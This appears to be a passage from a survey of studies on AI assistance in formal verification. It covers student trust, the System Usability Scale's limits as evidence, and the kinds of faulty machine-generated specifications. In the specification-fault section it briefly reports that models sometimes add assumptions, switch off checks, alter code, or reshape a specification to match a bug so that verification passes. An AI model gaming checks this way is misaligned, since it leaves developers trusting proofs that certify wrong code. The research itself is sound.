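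Checking with Dafny is a good reason to trust the model in the code-only task, but a weaker one in the specify-and-code task, because the model may have written the specification too.

Students' trust in GPT-4.1 did not always match their results. One student scored zero without the model and 19 with it, but still distrusted it and had little confidence in the solution. This student did not feel competent in Dafny and had not managed to write a line of code unaided. Another student, who was tired and got working code quickly, reported trusting the model strongly.

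In Capozucca and colleagues' study, students who trusted ChatGPT less wrote better specifications in both years. The researchers measured trust by asking students how confident they were in their specification and how much of that confidence came from ChatGPT's help. They classed students who answered "little" or "very little" as distrustful. They also measured how much editing it would take to turn ChatGPT's closest answer into each student's submission. The distrustful students' submissions generally differed more from ChatGPT's answers, which supports the questionnaire results.

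By the earlier definitions, both measures are closer to reliance than to trust. A student who could write the specification alone would count as distrustful, whatever they thought of ChatGPT. The correlation may therefore show only that stronger students needed less help, so it is poor evidence that distrust improves students' work.

### Why the results differ

Participants in all four studies had a checker whether or not they had AI assistance, so access to one cannot explain the different results. But the studies differed in what the checkers could confirm and in what the researchers counted as success.

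| Study | Who wrote the specification | What the checker could confirm | How researchers scored the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carreira and colleagues | Researchers in one task, students in the other | The code meets the specification | By hand, with partial credit |
| Collins and colleagues | Participants | The proof establishes the theorem as stated | By hand, all or nothing |
| Capozucca and colleagues | Students | The specification is consistent | By hand, with partial credit |
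| Huang and colleagues | Researchers | The fix meets the specification | By whether the fix verified |

Model strength is probably the most important difference between the studies. The two with negative results used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model. Carreira and colleagues used the newer GPT-4.1, and Collins and colleagues let people choose among the tools available in mid-2025. Capozucca and colleagues' results also suggest that model strength matters, since marks dropped by 18 percentage points with GPT-3.5 but by only about 2 with GPT-4, although the students were different.

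Models also had less training data in Eiffel and B than in mainstream languages, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Dafny is rare too. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million in Python.

Participants also had different amounts of room to improve. Without AI, the Porto students averaged below 50%, while the Luxembourg students already averaged above 70%. In Huang and colleagues' study, only the inexperienced programmers clearly gained. This suggests these models were most useful to people who would otherwise have got stuck, and could distract people who already knew what to do.

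Feedback from a checker helps only if the model can act on it. About 44% of the prompts in Huang and colleagues' study contained output from the tools, yet the AI group did worse. Feedback makes a large difference with stronger models. Breen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 restore missing proof annotations in Dafny programs that already had code and specifications. It succeeded on 54.6% of the programs in a single attempt, but on 88.9% when an agent could run Dafny, read the errors and try again. Most of the gain came within the first five attempts.

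### Which findings may not carry over to current agents

The poor results for bug fixing are the most likely to be out of date. In *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol*, Schena, Mustafin and Kotovich (2026) connected models directly to AutoProof, the verifier used in Huang and colleagues' study, and let them fix Eiffel programs without human help. Each model had up to ten attempts at each of 539 bugs. With full prompts, which included the verifier's errors and a short guide to Eiffel's syntax, GPT-5 Nano fixed 82% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 95%. Most successful fixes came on the first attempt.

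The bugs and their solutions were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. These were also not the same nine tasks. Still, a 95% success rate makes it unlikely that programmers with a current model would do worse than programmers without one. The hallucination loop should also waste less time, because an agent can run the verifier itself and discard a bad fix before anyone looks at it.

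Performance on Dafny has also risen. DafnyBench, which Breen and colleagues used, is a set of programs with missing proof annotations. The best original result on it was about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for a single newer model, and Breen and colleagues' agent reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Students who repeated Carreira and colleagues' experiment with such an agent would probably get verified solutions more often, and their prompting technique would probably matter less.

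Some of their advice may still be useful. In *The Formalization of two Computational Models in Dafny* (2026), Claude worked well as an agent on short, clear tasks such as helper lemmas, but it often ignored relevant code elsewhere in the project and had trouble with abstract material. Asking for one part at a time, as several of the top Porto students did, would suit an agent with these weaknesses.

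In Lean, agents now switch between tools themselves, as Collins and colleagues' most active participant did by hand. In *AutoformBench* (2026), Claude Code worked on 341 advanced formalization problems by running Lean, searching its library and editing files. It added 1,740 lines to finish one theorem. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that Claude Code built under the author's supervision. The agent's search for proofs took up most of the elapsed time. A new study of whether AI saves time would have to count the person's hours separately from the agent's.

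People's preferences may also have changed since Collins and colleagues' survey, in which only four respondents mentioned using Claude Code. Some respondents may have wanted to keep control in 2025 because the tools were unreliable, and might now delegate more. Others may value control for its own sake, and the survey cannot separate the two groups.

The finding about B specifications is harder to update, because success depended on matching an English description. Capozucca and colleagues expected ChatGPT to improve enough that teachers would have to change how they assess students. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) has since described an agent that turns English requirements into specifications in Event-B, a related notation. The agent completed 97.86% of the required proofs across 27 systems, averaging 74 minutes per system. Students with a current agent would therefore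 probably produce far more consistent specifications than the Luxembourg students did with ChatGPT.

However, consistency would not show that the specifications were right. Wang and colleagues asked several AI systems, including PAT-Agent, to specify a search for the smallest value of a function. PAT-Agent's specification set the current value to 3 at the start, and no later step could change it. The search could finish only when the current value equalled the minimum, so the specification worked only for functions whose smallest value was 3. An automatic check of the specification's possible states found no error.

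## What the System Usability Scale can and cannot say about a verification tool

The seven students in Faria and colleagues' study also rated the AI tool's usability. Their scores averaged 74.6 out of 100 on the *System Usability Scale* (SUS), a ten-question survey that people fill in after trying a product, and Faria and colleagues interpreted this as good usability. SUS is the usual choice for such ratings. Lewis (2018), in *The System Usability Scale*, reports that it made up 43% of the questionnaires given at the end of industrial usability studies. SUS measures how usable a product seems to its users, so a tool's score doesn't show whether the specifications they accept from it are correct.

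### Ten questions and a formula

John Brooke developed the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1984 at Digital Equipment, a computer manufacturer. The company tested its office software by having customers work through exercises for 20 minutes to an hour without help. Brooke explains in *SUS* (1995) that people could be very frustrated by the end and would probably not finish a questionnaire of more than 25 questions.

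To find a shorter set of statements, Brooke wrote 50 candidates and chose two programs, one that people agreed was really easy to use and one that was almost impossible even for experts. Twenty colleagues, from secretaries to systems programmers, rated both programs on every statement. Brooke kept the ten statements that drew the most extreme responses. Five favourable and five unfavourable statements alternate, so that people have to read each one before answering.

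Respondents answer each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A favourable statement earns the answer minus 1, and an unfavourable one earns 5 minus the answer, so each is worth 0 to 4 points:

SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (answer − 1) over odd items + sum of (5 − answer) over even items]

The ten items can earn at most 40 points, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches the range to 100. Here is one invented set of answers:

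| Item | Statement, shortened | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would like to use it frequently | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Would need a technical person's support | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | Functions well integrated | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Too much inconsistency | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it very quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | Very cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
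| 9 | Felt very confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | Had to learn a lot before getting going | 3 | 2 |

The points add up to 30, which gives a score of 75. Someone who mildly agreed with every favourable statement and mildly disagreed with every unfavourable one would get 75 too, so the students' average of 74.6 corresponds to mild approval.

The alternating statements cause mistakes. Lewis describes a survey in which about 17% of completed questionnaires contained errors, apparently because people forgot to switch between agreeing and disagreeing. At that rate, about one of the seven students would have made such an error. Researchers also make mistakes, and three of 27 data sets that other teams contributed to later research had incorrect scores.

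The entry *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) in the HRI Scale Database, a university catalogue of questionnaires, notes that Brooke's original paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Other researchers have since provided much of the missing evidence. Across the later studies that Lewis reviews, the scale's reliability averaged about 0.91, where 1 would mean the ten items were perfectly consistent with each other. This consistency does not show that the items measure what they are meant to measure.

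### What counts as a good score

System Usability Scale scores are usually compared with an average of 68, which Lewis traces to 446 studies with more than 5,000 individual responses. A score of 75 does not mean that a product is 75% usable or that it beats 75% of other products. Lewis and Jeff Sauro turned the 446 studies into a grading curve, on which a score of 74.6 earns a B and falls between the 70th and 79th percentiles.

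A second benchmark links SUS scores to descriptive labels. Bangor, Kortum and Miller (2009), in *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean*, added an eleventh question to the survey and gave it to 964 people who had just tested products such as websites and phones. For the new question, respondents rated the product's user-friendliness with one of seven labels, from "worst imaginable" to "best imaginable".

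| Label chosen | Average SUS score | Typical range (one standard deviation either side) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 85.5 | 75 to 96 | 289 |
| Good | 71.4 | 60 to 83 | 345 |
| OK | 50.9 | 37 to 65 | 211 |
| Poor | 35.7 | 23 to 48 | 72 |

The Dafny tool's score of 74.6 is closest to "good". The labels' score ranges overlap, so a score of 62 or 80 could easily fit either of two labels. The same people gave both the labels and the scores at the same time, so the strong correlation between them (0.82) shows that people were consistent about how a product felt, but not that the product did its job.

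The two benchmarks can also conflict. Bangor and colleagues had earlier proposed a school-style grading scale, in which a score in the 70s is a C. They also found that some project teams took "OK" to mean a product needed no more work, although products rated "OK" averaged 50.9, far below the usual score.

Expectations also differ by product. Lewis cites a survey in which more than 1,000 people rated everyday products. Excel scored 56.5, Word 76.2 and Google's search page 92.7. A spreadsheet does far more than a search box, so Excel's low score doesn't make it a failure. Lewis therefore advises comparing a product with its direct competitors where possible. A program verifier is probably closer to Excel than to a search box, so a score of 74.6 may be more impressive than it looks on the general curve.

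### The study of the Dafny AI Assistant

The students rated the Dafny AI Assistant, which extends the Dafny add-on for Visual Studio Code. *A VS Code Plug-in for Automated Software Verification* (Trigo, 2024) apparently describes the assistant's first version, and Honorato developed it further in *AI-Assisted Formal Specification and Verification in Dafny* (2025). Faria and colleagues published the user study in January 2026.

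The user selects a routine or a whole file and asks for preconditions and postconditions, loop invariants, or both. The tool sends the code and any verifier messages to a language model. If the reply fails to verify, the tool tries again with a model from another company. When a version verifies, the tool puts it straight into the user's file. If none does, it shows the version that came closest and leaves the user to work out what is wrong. Users therefore have much less reason to read a successful attempt than a failed one.

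The seven participants were master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny. Each had six programs to annotate:

| Type of program | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems | Checking whether a number is prime |
| Reading an array | Finding the smallest value | Checking whether an array is a heap, a partly ordered arrangement |
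| Changing an array | Selection sort | Reversing the array |

Four students did the first set with the tool and the second by hand, and the other three did the reverse. In this *crossover design*, each student worked both ways, so a strong student raised the results for both methods, and nobody did the same program twice. Students had up to 15 minutes for each program and an hour in total, and then filled in the SUS questionnaire.

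| | With the tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 85.7% | 42.1% |
| Average time | 6.2 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

Seven students with three programs each make 21 attempts for each way of working. The 85.7% success rate matches 18 of 21, but the 42.1% rate for work by hand matches no count out of 21, since 8 of 21 is 38.1% and 9 of 21 is 42.9%. With 21 or fewer attempts, only 8 of 19 rounds to 42.1%, so two attempts by hand are probably missing.

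Neither the paper nor the abstract of Honorato's thesis, which gives the same percentages, explains this. The time limits may be the reason, since six programs at 15 minutes each would take 90 minutes and students had only 60. A student who spent 6.2 minutes on each program with the tool and the full 15 on each of the others would need about 64 minutes, and might not have started the last one. The tool's advantage stays large whether both missing attempts are counted as failures, which lowers the success rate by hand to 38.1%, or as successes, which raises it to 47.6%.

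The time saving is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't say whether the averages include failed attempts. If they do, and every failure used the full 15 minutes, then successful attempts averaged about 4.8 minutes with the tool and 5.8 by hand, and most of the apparent saving came from failing less often. If the averages cover only successes, they compare 18 attempts with the tool to 8 by hand, and those 8 were probably on the easier programs.

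The students probably also used older models than those that annotated 98.2% of Faria and colleagues' benchmark programs. Honorato tested the tool with a combination of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, which succeeded on 85% of 100 programs within three attempts. With current models, students would probably succeed more often and might rate the tool more highly, but they would also see fewer of the failures that make them stop and read.

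The students filled in the questionnaire once, for the tool, and not for plain Dafny. The study can therefore show that they found the tool usable, but not that they found it more usable than Dafny alone.

### How precise is an average of seven people?

Seven other students from a similar course would have given a somewhat different average. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval:

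mean ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of people, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier that grows as samples shrink. For seven people, t is 2.45. Faria and colleagues report only the mean, so we have to assume a value for s. If s is 12.5, the margin is 2.45 × 12.5 / 2.65, or about 12 points either way, and the interval runs from 63 to 86. On Lewis and Sauro's curve, that interval covers grades from C− to A+.

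Even this interval is probably too narrow. A standard deviation of 12.5 is roughly how much the averages of whole studies vary, and individual scores vary more. In Bangor and colleagues' data, fewer than 5% of studies averaged below 50, but 18% of individual questionnaires did. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, puts the typical standard deviation at about 20% of a questionnaire's range, which is 20 points for SUS. With that standard deviation, the margin for seven people is 18.5 points, and the interval runs from 56 to 93.

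One student can greatly affect such an average. If a single student had scored the tool 35 points lower, the mean would have dropped 5 points to 69.6, close to the general average.

The formula also assumes that averages follow a symmetrical bell curve. Clark, Dabkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting*, point out that this assumption can fail for small SUS samples, especially when the scores are skewed. The interval may then extend past 100, the maximum score, or be too wide to match any one label. They propose using either a form of bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the collected scores, or a Bayesian method that draws on earlier SUS data. The bootstrap needs the individual scores, so researchers with seven participants would do well to publish all seven scores.

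Small samples are more useful for comparing two products that differ clearly. Lewis describes an experiment in which 123 employees of a financial company rated two websites, and the full group significantly preferred one. Random subgroups of 8 people reached the same conclusion with SUS 75% of the time, and subgroups of 12 always did. None of the four other questionnaires did as well. If the students had also rated plain Dafny, even seven of them might have been enough to reveal a large difference.

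### Comparisons with other tools

*Prompt-with-Me* (Li, Sergeyuk and Izadi, 2025) reports a similar score for a different kind of AI programming tool, an add-on for JetBrains code editors that helps developers store and improve their prompts for language models. Eleven developers tried it and gave it an average SUS score of 73. The 1.6-point gap between the two tools is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so it is not evidence that one is more usable.

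Even a large gap would be hard to interpret. Brooke warned that comparing systems built for different purposes is like "comparing apples and oranges", though he thought subjective ratings allowed broader comparisons than other measures did. Scores also vary with experience. According to MeasuringU, people with at least five years' experience of a program give it SUS scores about 11% higher than people with less than three. Dafny experts might therefore rate the same assistant more highly than students in their sixth week, or they might find that it gets in their way, and only a study of experts could show which.

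Researchers have also evaluated proof tools without reducing usability to a single score. Beckert and Grebing review several of these studies in *Interactive Theorem Proving*. In one, Aitken and Melham recorded people thinking aloud as they used the proof assistants Isabelle and HOL, and proposed typical user errors as a measure of usability. In another, Merriam and Harrison examined three provers for points where a user could make a mistake that took a long time to recover from. Findings like these show developers what to change, which a SUS score was not designed to do.

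Beckert and Grebing's work with KeY, another interactive verifier, concerns the gap between a person's plan for a proof and what the prover has done. The gap can open when the prover applies many steps automatically, because the person has to study the result to find out where the proof stands. One sign of the gap is that a user keeps inspecting the proof without deciding on a next step. When an AI tool inserts a page of annotations, a researcher could look for the same sign by recording how long users spend on the annotations and whether they can explain them afterwards.

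Their review also mentions Goguen's three roles for users of proof tools: prover, reader and specifier. One person may play all three, and the needs of these roles can conflict. A tool that fills in long annotations automatically may suit the prover, who wants to finish the proof, but frustrate the reader, who has to understand it. SUS combines these experiences into one number. Students who had an hour to get programs verified were mostly acting as provers, so their SUS score of 74.6 is weak evidence about how well the tool supports reading and judging specifications.

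### Confidence without correctness

Brooke discusses three kinds of usability measure from an international standard. *Effectiveness* covers whether people complete their tasks and how good their output is, *efficiency* covers the time and effort they spend, and *satisfaction* covers how they feel about the system. SUS is a measure of satisfaction, and none of its ten statements is about whether the output was right.

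People can like a product and still fail with it. In the studies that Lewis reviews, SUS scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.50 with the share of tasks that people completed, so they accounted for between 5% and 25% of the variation in success. Bangor and colleagues saw some participants give good scores after failing their tasks and others give poor scores after succeeding.

The link is probably weaker still for specifications. Someone who accepts a weak postcondition sees the verifier report success and has no reason to be dissatisfied, whereas someone who can't find the checkout page on a shopping site knows that they have failed and may rate the site lower.

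Item 9 makes this worse because confidence raises the score whether or not it is justified. Suppose that, for the earlier linear search routine, an AI tool generates the postcondition that also allows a result of -7. Two developers start from the answers in the table above, which give a score of 75. The first sees that the routine verified, doesn't read the postcondition, and feels more confident, so the answer to item 9 rises from 4 to 5 and the score rises to 77.5. The second reads the postcondition and finds the mistake. This developer feels less confident and finds the tool less easy to use and more cumbersome, so the answers to items 9, 3 and 8 each change by one step and the score falls to 67.5, 10 points below the first developer's.

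A useful warning could lower the score in the same way. If the assistant asked its user to confirm that negative results other than -1 should be allowed, some people would find the question annoying and rate the tool lower.

Item 9 is not a good measure of confidence in the output either. It is about how confident people felt *using the system*, so a student might answer with the menus in mind. Students also answer it only once for the whole session, so their answers cannot show whether they were more confident about their correct specifications than their wrong ones. Lewis gives formulas for estimating the average answer to each item from the overall score, and a score of 74.6 gives an expected average of 4.0 for item 9. An average well above that would have been a reason to check whether the students' results justified their confidence, but Faria and colleagues did not publish answers to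 individual items.

Their study could not have revealed much over-reliance, because the researchers supplied tests that would pass only with a correct specification. For example, if the task is to find the smallest value in an array, a generated postcondition might require only that the result be no larger than any value in the array. For [4, 2, 7], this allows 2, but also 1 or -50. A test asserting that the answer is 2 would then fail to verify, and the student would know that something was wrong. Without the test, the verifier could report success with the same postcondition.

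This was a sensible way to measure whether the tool helps people finish a task, but a student could trust every suggestion blindly and still do well because the tests did the checking. Developers often start with no such tests, or with tests that the same AI system wrote. The 85.7% success rate shows how often students finished with a reliable check in place, but doesn't measure how often they would accept a wrong specification without one.

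### What to measure alongside SUS

The most direct addition would be a count of the faulty specifications that people accept. Researchers could have the tool produce some correct specifications and some with known faults, withhold the tests, and ask participants which specifications they would use. The study would also need to count the correct specifications that people reject, because otherwise a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

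Researchers could also ask participants to rate their confidence in each judgement of a specification, from 0 to 100%, before revealing the answer. Subtracting the share of correct judgements from the average confidence gives a simple measure of calibration. Overconfidence on some specifications can cancel out underconfidence on others, so it helps to look separately at the specifications people were most certain about, which they are least likely to check again.

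Workload is easy to add because a standard questionnaire exists. Li and colleagues gave their 11 developers the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which measures how demanding a task felt, and reported an average of 21, which they describe as low. A low score for a verification tool could mean that the tool made specifications easier to understand, or that people stopped trying to understand them. Comparing workload with the number of errors people accepted would help to distinguish these explanations.

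Finally, researchers should measure how well people do later without the tool. The crossover design is unsuitable for this because all seven students worked both with and without the assistant within the same hour, so nobody could attribute a difference a month later to the tool. Researchers would have to assign some students to learn with the assistant and others without it, then give everyone the same task unaided. The result would matter more for students, who are supposed to be learning to judge specifications, than for experts who already can.

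This takes more effort than a questionnaire. Researchers have to write convincing faulty specifications, establish which ones are wrong, and recruit enough participants to count errors reliably. If seven people each judge four faulty specifications, one careless participant could account for a seventh of the possible errors.

### Why SUS is still worth using

SUS is free and short, and researchers have used it so widely that they can compare a new score with earlier ones. It also measures ease of learning, which matters because people have long found verification tools hard to learn, and a developer who gives up on Dafny after an afternoon gets no benefit from its guarantees. Three of the ten items concern the difficulty of learning a system and the need for expert help, both obvious obstacles for newcomers to verification.

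The System Usability Scale (SUS) works best for following one tool over time. Digital Equipment wanted a measure for comparing successive versions of a product, and Bangor and colleagues found that SUS scores responded to changes in a design. The Dafny AI Assistant's developers could give the questionnaire to similar groups before and after a redesign, with the same tasks each time.

Suppose the new version made users read each postcondition before inserting it. If its SUS score fell by five points but users accepted half as many faulty specifications, most teams would want to keep the change and try to make it less annoying. If they had only the SUS score, they would probably remove it.

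## How machine-generated specifications go wrong

An experiment that asks people to spot faulty specifications should use faults that models actually produce. Recent studies describe five kinds, and with most of them the user still sees an ordinary report of success.

### Five kinds of fault

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a *weak specification* for a Rust routine that should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated postcondition required the result to have the minimum length, but not to come from the collection. If the collection holds [1, 2] and [3], the routine could return [9] and still satisfy the postcondition.

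*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an *over-strong specification* that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in Rocq for a routine that returns the first of the longest strings in a list. The specification required every position where the result occurs to be no later than the position of any longest string. In the list ["a", "a"], the result "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0, which no routine can satisfy.

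A single specification can have both a precondition that is too strong and a postcondition that is too weak. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java method that swaps a letter between upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. The generated precondition admits only characters from "A" to "z" in the computer's character order, which excludes "+" and "~", even though the method handles them correctly. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so "b" could become "Q". OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepted the method with this specification.

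The simplest kind of *vacuous specification* is a missing one. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 Java specifications, nearly all written by language models, that had passed the OpenJML verifier. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in more than half of those cases the model had returned the original method without any annotations.

A *misled specification* copies an error from the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, use a puzzle about a growing diamond of cells. A diamond of order 1 is a single cell, and each later order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous diamond, so the sizes start 1, 5, 13. The correct formula for order n is 2n(n − 1) + 1. If a programmer mistakenly typed 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives 5 for order 1, a model that derives the postcondition from the code would require the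 wrong formula, and the proof would succeed. This specification would also reject a correct program, which a weak specification would not do.

Finally, a specification can *rest on unproved assumptions*. When GPT-5.5 received the puzzle together with correct code, it defined the number of cells through two axioms, which are statements that the verifier accepts without proof. The first was that order 1 has one cell, and the second was that order n has 4(n − 1) more cells than order n − 1. Both are true, but the verifier would also have accepted false axioms. If one axiom gave order 1 one cell and another gave it two, the contradiction would let a solver prove any postcondition. Models sometimes add assumptions, switch off checks or change the code to make a proof succeed, and Faria and colleagues built guardrails against these shortcuts into their tool.

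| Fault | Does the verifier accept the code? | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes, including some wrong code | Success |
| Over-strong postcondition | Only if the code happens to meet it | Success, or an error that looks like a bug in the code |
| Over-strong precondition | Yes | Success, then errors in verified code that calls the routine with ordinary inputs |
| Vacuous | Yes, almost whatever the code does | Success |
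| Misled | Yes, because it describes the faulty code | Success for a program with a bug |
| Unproved assumptions | Yes, if the assumptions are enough for the proof | Success, unless the tool lists assumptions or the user looks for them |

### Why the error rates differ so much

Published success rates for generated specifications range from about a quarter to nearly all. Faria and colleagues judged 106 of 110 Dafny specifications equivalent to experts' versions. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave models 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, along with each contest's requirement, without saying that the code was wrong. A good specification should make verification of these programs fail, and for the right reason. Yang and colleagues asked six models to specify the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, and wrote their own specifications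 for comparison.

| Study | What the models received | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faria and colleagues | Working Dafny code, comments and tests | Equivalent to an expert's specification | 106 of 110 (96%) |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Faulty C code and the requirement | Verification fails, and the specification rejects more than 40% of the code's wrong outputs in tests | 24% to 26%, depending on the model |
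| Yang and colleagues, six models together | Working Python code and a description | Provably accepts every right answer tested, with no proof that it accepts a wrong one | 59 of 164 (36.0%) |
| Yang and colleagues, human authors | Not applicable | The same | 50 of 164 (30.5%) |

Much of the difference comes from whether the code is correct. A model that describes the code it is given will usually produce a good specification if the code works, but a misled one if the code has a bug. GPT-5.5's specifications caused the verifier to accept 33 of the 903 faulty programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues classified 27 of these specifications (81.82%) as misled and 6 as weak. That percentage is based on few cases, and the split was more even for the other two models. GPT-5.4-mini had 48 misled specifications among 83 false acceptances, and DeepSeek-v4-pro had 36 among 69.

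With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 33 of 903 faulty programs and only 126 of 500 correct ones, so about one in five accepted programs was faulty. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, more than half were. These shares depend heavily on how many of the programs tested are faulty, which was almost two thirds in this benchmark. If only one program in ten had a bug, the same acceptance rates would make about 2% of accepted programs faulty with GPT-5.5 and about 7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

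Most false acceptances involved fairly simple programs, because those are the ones a verifier can handle. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, the verifier accepted 29 of the 72 faulty programs that had no branches or loops, but only 4 of the 307 with nested loops. The lower rate was not due to better specifications, as the verifier could not prove any of the 172 correct programs with nested loops either.

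Tests also guided the models in Faria and colleagues' experiment. If a model was misled or wrote a weak specification, the specification would often have failed a test and gone back to the model for repair. In the main experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the models had one attempt, with no tests and with extended reasoning turned off.

In another version, the model first derived the specification from the requirement alone, then revised it using the verifier's messages and a second model's evaluation. This raised the average success rate on faulty programs from 25% to 29%. But GPT-5.5 did best after the first round of repair and then got worse. When the code is faulty, a model can clear the verifier's error by changing the specification until it matches the bug.

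The puzzle about diamonds shows that, even when the code is right, a specification copied from it can verify while one closer to the requirement fails. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it repeated the formula as the postcondition and the proof succeeded. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote the definition based on axioms, which is closer to the puzzle's wording, and the verifier could not prove that the formula met that definition. Across the three models, 22.7% of specifications for correct programs verified when the model was given only the code, compared with 18.5% when it was also given the requirement.

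### What counts as a correct specification

The two figures from Yang and colleagues are easy to misread because a specification counted as validated only if Gemini 3 Pro Preview could prove in Rocq that it accepted every right answer tested, an average of 756 per problem. Gemini managed this for 50 of the 164 human specifications, or 30.5%. The other 114 may well be correct, since the researchers who wrote them had years of experience in theorem proving and reviewed each other's work. The 30.5% rate therefore reflects the prover's limits more than the quality of the human specifications.

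The models' 36.0% success rate combines the successes of six systems, so they had up to six chances at each problem, while the people, who scored 30.5%, had one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models outperform people. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reached 28.05%. Many of the models' failures were compilation errors rather than misunderstandings of the problem. Only 14.6% of GPT-4o's specifications compiled, compared with 78.0% of Gemini's. Among the best three models, the most common cause of compilation errors was mixing up types, such as Rocq's two kinds of whole number.

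*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) measured whether specifications preserved the intended behaviour separately from whether the code verified. VeriFast verifies programs that manipulate memory, and it needs many annotations stating which part of the program may use which memory. The researchers gave models 303 C functions with their intended behaviour written in English or in VeriFast's own notation. By their manual count, 92% of the resulting preconditions and postconditions preserved that behaviour, but only 31.4% of the functions verified. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from the models' poor knowledge of this kind of verifier. Counting only successful proofs would have made the specifications look much worse than they were.

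Judging equivalence is another source of disagreement. For 29 HumanEval problems, Yang and colleagues had both a human and a generated specification that passed every test. The prover showed that 9 pairs were equivalent. For 3 more, it could prove implication in only one direction, but the researchers inspected these pairs and found them equivalent too. The remaining 17 are unresolved. Proof alone therefore gives an equivalence rate of 31%, although the true rate could be far higher.

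Wang, Chen and colleagues ran up to 40 tests against each specification instead of proving equivalence, then sorted the results using numerical thresholds. Their labels agreed only moderately with human analysis. In a sample of 50 GPT-5.5 specifications, human analysts found 15 correct, while the automatic method found 7. The method also left 303 of the model's 727 well-formed specifications unclassified, often because they used definitions too complex for the test tool. The estimate that about a quarter were good is therefore probably too low for GPT-5.5.

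### Four scores instead of one

Judging tools by how many programs verify can favour those that produce vacuous specifications. Houdini, a tool that predates language models, proposes many annotations from templates and deletes those the verifier refutes. In Misu and colleagues' comparison, it produced verified specifications for 94.2% of 120 Java methods, while the best combination of language model and prompt reached 68.3%. But a verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini kept contradictory ones. In 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

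*Spec-Harness* replaces the single count with four scores. It runs a trusted version of the method to collect inputs and outputs, then alters some outputs to make them wrong. It then uses OpenJML to try to prove that the specification allows or forbids each case. If OpenJML can prove neither, the case does not count.

The method for changing case provides a small illustration. Suppose there are four tests, in which "b" becomes "B", "z" becomes "Z", "Z" becomes "z" and "+" stays the same. The altered outputs are "7", "Y", "y" and a comma, in that order. The generated specification would score as follows:

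| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Right outputs that the specification allows | 4 of 4 |
| Postcondition completeness | Wrong outputs that it forbids | 1 of 4 |
| Precondition correctness | Valid inputs that it admits | 3 of 4 |
| Precondition completeness | Inputs that make the method fail, and that it excludes | Undefined, because no input makes this method fail |

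The specification forbids only "7", because it is not a capital letter. The low completeness score indicates that the postcondition is too weak, and the excluded "+" indicates that the precondition is too strong. Nobody could tell from a single quality score which clause to change, or whether to strengthen or weaken it.

Of the verified specifications in the study, 35.6% scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures. Another 18.9% allowed every correct output but ruled out fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. The 0.75 threshold is only a rough guide to quality, as it matched the overall judgement of two experienced Java programmers on 67 of the 100 specifications they rated. Most disagreements came from preconditions that excluded valid inputs, a flaw that the two postcondition scores can miss.

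Most of these specifications came from older models, but newer models have the same problem. Misu and colleagues also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model gpt-6.1-sol. When the agent could consult only the verifier, it produced verified specifications for 88% of the 120 methods, and 60% of the methods had one that met the threshold. On another 120 methods, the figures were 74% and 25%. When the agent could also see the four scores, the share meeting the threshold rose to 75% on the first set and 41% on the second, measured on tests the agent had not seen.

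Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote better specifications when it had the scores, but it verified fewer of them. On the second set, the share that met the threshold rose from 23% to 28%, while the verification rate, which is the usual measure, fell from 68% to 45%.

### A perfect score for an unusable specification

*Beyond Type-checking* shows why preconditions need their own score. Its researchers wrote several specifications for a simple requirement, to take any whole number x and return any larger number y. They tested whether each postcondition accepted six right answers and rejected six wrong ones, and separately whether the precondition admitted the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

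| Precondition | Postcondition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Required inputs admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| None | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| False | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

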